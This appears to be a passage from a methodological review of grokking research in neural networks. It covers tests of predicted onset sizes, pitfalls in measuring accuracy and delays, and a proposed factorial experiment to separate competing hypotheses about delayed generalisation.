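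They still found sizes at which all ten seeds grokked for the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none for 193, 197 or 199. The first three are misses for the prediction, but they lie within the 95% interval for the critical prime, which runs from 149 to 193. That interval covers most of the larger primes they tested, so the result supports the trend more than the exact value. Grokking also occurred above the interval, with a positive delay in 30 of 190 runs at 199.

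Many of the delays near the onset were also very short. For prime 107, the shortest delays at three neighbouring sizes were 0, 1 and 2 epochs, and an epoch was about a dozen steps. The study therefore predicts where a delay first becomes measurable, which may differ from where long delays begin. Its results are evidence about the relative speeds of memorising and generalising, and so about the delay, but not about why training eventually favours the generalising solution.

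The evidence is weaker when other settings vary. Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the onset in 19 of 42 cases with different weight decays, 6 of 25 with different learning rates and 5 of 15 with different initial scales. For weight decay and learning rate, using the crossing did not detectably improve on predictions from the prime and the setting alone. The initial scale results were inconclusive. Networks trained without weight decay still had dropout, so they do not show what happens without any explicit regularisation.

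### Criteria fixed before the experiment

Ootani set the predictions and the criteria for success before comparing networks of different sizes, which left less room to reinterpret failures. The tasks were ten-by-ten tables, small enough to test every entry. The main series had 360 runs, using networks with 12,000, 1 million or 50 million weights, all trained from random starting weights.

Two regularities from earlier work held at every network size: the exact limit on accuracy and the longer delay with conflicting codes. The third, that networks generalise most often at an intermediate weight decay, did not hold. With decays of 0.1 and 0.3, all 12 networks generalised at every size. With a decay of 0.01, 10 of the 12 small networks generalised, compared with 8 of the 12 medium networks and 1 of the 12 large ones. Even at the original size, generalisation did not become rarer at strong decay.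 The earlier experiments had started from a network pretrained on text, and Ootani concludes that the pattern depended on the training set-up.

A secondary prediction, that larger networks would fall further below the exact limit, also failed. Reporting these failures makes the successes more credible. But the predictions extended earlier observations and did not follow from any one hypothesis about grokking, so their success does not favour any hypothesis over the others. The results also limit how far Song and Ye's formulas apply. Their larger networks needed fewer epochs to generalise, whereas Ootani's median time on the easiest coding rose with network size, from 700 epochs to 900 and then 2,300.

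### How measurement can change the conclusion

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Manir and Rupa describe a plateau at 19.9% test accuracy as near chance, although guessing among 97 answers would be right about 1% of the time. Their network adds the embeddings of the two numbers, so it must give the same answer to a + b and b + a. The training set contains 20% of all the sums, so about 20% of the held-out sums appear in it with the numbers swapped. The network had probably generalised to those sums and almost no others.

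Thresholds can also turn a small difference in accuracy into a different result. The same network later levelled off at 99.35% test accuracy, just above the 99% at which Manir and Rupa count a network as having generalised. If it had levelled off at 98.9%, they would have recorded that it never generalised. Test loss has no cut-off, but a few confidently wrong answers can dominate it, so it is best to report both accuracy and loss.

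How an experimenter measures training accuracy can also shift both the predicted and the observed onset of grokking. Song and Ye measured it while dropout switched off some neurons, but measured test accuracy with all neurons active. When they also measured training accuracy on random labels with all neurons active, networks appeared to memorise 2 to 14 times faster.

Unfinished runs can reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa trained five networks with two layers and five with eight. Averaging only the runs that generalised makes the eight-layer networks look more than twice as fast:

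| Layers | Delays of the five runs, in steps | Mean of finished runs | Median of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000; unfinished | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| 8 | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000; unfinished; unfinished | 33,333 | 48,000 |

The median, which counts an unfinished run as longer than any finished one, favours the two-layer networks, but five runs are too few to be conclusive. The deeper networks were also wider and had extra features to stabilise training, so depth was not the only difference. Ootani handles unfinished runs with survival curves, which estimate the share of networks that have not yet generalised at each point in training.

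With only a few seeds, a random difference can also look like an effect. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights using different numbers of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them. This alone changed whether the network generalised for 49 of 300 seeds, but the overall share that generalised did not detectably change. A comparison based on one seed would therefore have about a one-in-six chance of showing an apparent effect of thread count. Even with ten seeds, the estimated share is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction. These networks memorised only slightly before they generalised, so the result is more about whether a network generalises in time than about how long the delay lasts.

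Measuring a network's internal structure too early can mislead. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* tracks effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings spread. Two feed-forward networks, trained at slightly different fixed norms, had ranks of about 46 and 48 when test accuracy rose, but about 42 and 12 after much longer training. The final measurement also needs checking, because in some networks the rank fell again after it had seemed to settle.

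Taking the best accuracy from a run creates a different error. Ootani's tests had only 30 equations, and each run included about 150 evaluations, so each network had many chances to get a lucky score. When Ootani used the highest score instead of the final one, four networks appeared to exceed the exact limit on accuracy.

Even the scale of a graph's time axis affects how sudden grokking looks. On the usual logarithmic axis, Power and colleagues' million-step run looks like a long plateau followed by a fast rise. On a linear axis, the plateau would take up the first tenth of the graph and the rise the other nine tenths.

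### One name for several processes

Similar curves can also have different causes, which test accuracy alone would not distinguish. In Gning and Dohmatob's model with 400 examples and 360 noise features, test accuracy stays low mainly because the network learns the core feature slowly. With 395 noise features, the weights on the noise also settle very slowly, so test accuracy can remain below its target after the network has nearly finished learning the core feature.

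A network can generalise without losing what it memorised. Leon contrasts parity tasks, in which a small subnetwork takes over, with Hu's four-cluster task, in which the network still fits the wrong training labels after it generalises. An account in which the generalising solution replaces the memorising one fits the parity tasks better than the four-cluster task.

Examining the finished network may not reveal why it generalised late. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, changing only a multiplier on the weights turned delayed generalisation into ordinary learning. On the physics task, for most seeds, the network reached nearly the same final accuracy and loss with or without the delay. Checking whether the same interventions shorten both delays is a more useful way to decide whether two cases of grokking have the same cause.

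### A factorial experiment

Most studies vary one setting at a time, so they can miss interactions like the one between activation function and training setting. A factorial experiment trains networks at every combination of settings. One could train a small transformer without layer normalisation on addition modulo 113, using AdamW, no dropout and these levels:

- initial weights at the standard scale or three times as large;
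- weight decay of 0, 0.1 or 1;
- the standard 32-bit loss or a numerically accurate version;
- full batches or small minibatches;
- 30% or 50% of the table for training.

This gives 48 combinations, or 1,440 runs at 30 seeds per combination. Every combination should use the same seeds, so that starting weights differ only in scale. Runs need a generous time limit, and those that do not generalise within it should stay in the analysis as unfinished. The table shows four of the most informative combinations, all with standard initial weights.

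| Weight decay | Batch | Loss | Hypotheses that allow late generalisation | Hypotheses with no drive for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | Accurate | Lazy-to-rich change; competition, if something else favours efficient circuits | Slingshots; random walk; steady drift; competition driven only by weight decay |
| None | Full | Standard | The same, and slingshots | Random walk; steady drift; competition driven only by weight decay |
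| None | Small | Accurate | Lazy-to-rich change; random walk; extended competition | Slingshots; steady drift; competition driven only by weight decay |
| 1 | Full | Accurate | Competition; steady drift; large weight norm; lazy-to-rich change | Random walk |

If networks generalised in the first combination, none of the drives in the last column would be necessary. If they didn't generalise there but did with minibatches, that would be good evidence for noise. The representation hypothesis is missing from the table because it does not specify what keeps the embeddings moving after the network has fitted its training data.

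Varying the scale of the initial weights separates the hypotheses when weight decay is present. Under the formula in *Omnigrok*, tripling the initial norm adds ln 3/(ηγ) steps to the delay, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 1,100 steps with a decay of 1 and 11,000 with a decay of 0.1. Varma and colleagues expect something other than initial scale to cause the delay in arithmetic, so they would predict a smaller effect. Larger initial weights also keep the features closer to fixed (lazier training), so an effect of scale would not show whether the norm or the fixed features mattered. Separating those two would require varying the output scale independently.

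A smaller training set should lengthen the delay under nearly every hypothesis, so that result alone would not help much to distinguish between them. Testing whether the effect persists without weight decay would be more useful. The representation hypothesis predicts that it should, provided something else drives generalisation, because a smaller training set still imposes fewer equations on the embeddings. If weight decay is all that drives the competition, the competition hypothesis gives no reason to expect generalisation without it.

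### Whether regularising effects add up

Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay adds to at least one other, unknown effect that favours efficient circuits. As it stands, the proposal is hard to refute, because one can adjust the unknown effect to fit any delay before generalisation.

One way to make it testable is to assume that the speed of the transition is proportional to the total regularising pressure. Then

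1/delay = k(γ + γ₀),

where γ is the weight decay, γ₀ is the strength of the other effect and k is a constant. A graph of 1/delay against weight decay should be a straight line that meets the vertical axis above zero.

Manir and Rupa's feed-forward networks took about 220,000, 45,000 and 25,000 steps to generalise at weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. A straight line fitted to the reciprocals of these delays predicts that a network without weight decay would take roughly 750,000 steps. But the fit uses only three points, each averaged over a few seeds, and a line through the first two alone predicts about 8 million. The data are also compatible with weight decay being the only cause of generalisation, in which case a network without it would never generalise.

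*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits a power law in which generalising time falls less steeply with weight decay than it would under simple inverse proportion. This could reflect a second effect, but it could also arise because the fit leaves out runs that never grokked. If those runs had weak decay and would have taken longest to generalise, excluding them would also flatten the relation.

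A better test would add a second regulariser whose strength the experimenter can control, such as dropout. If the effects add, a given amount of dropout should increase 1/delay by the same amount at every level of weight decay. The additive proposal would fail if dropout helped only when weight decay was present, or if combining the two slowed generalisation. It would also fail if the line predicted generalisation at zero decay within a million steps, but networks trained several times longer did not generalise. Its proponents could then defend a more flexible version only by measuring the other effect independently of the delay it is meant to explain.
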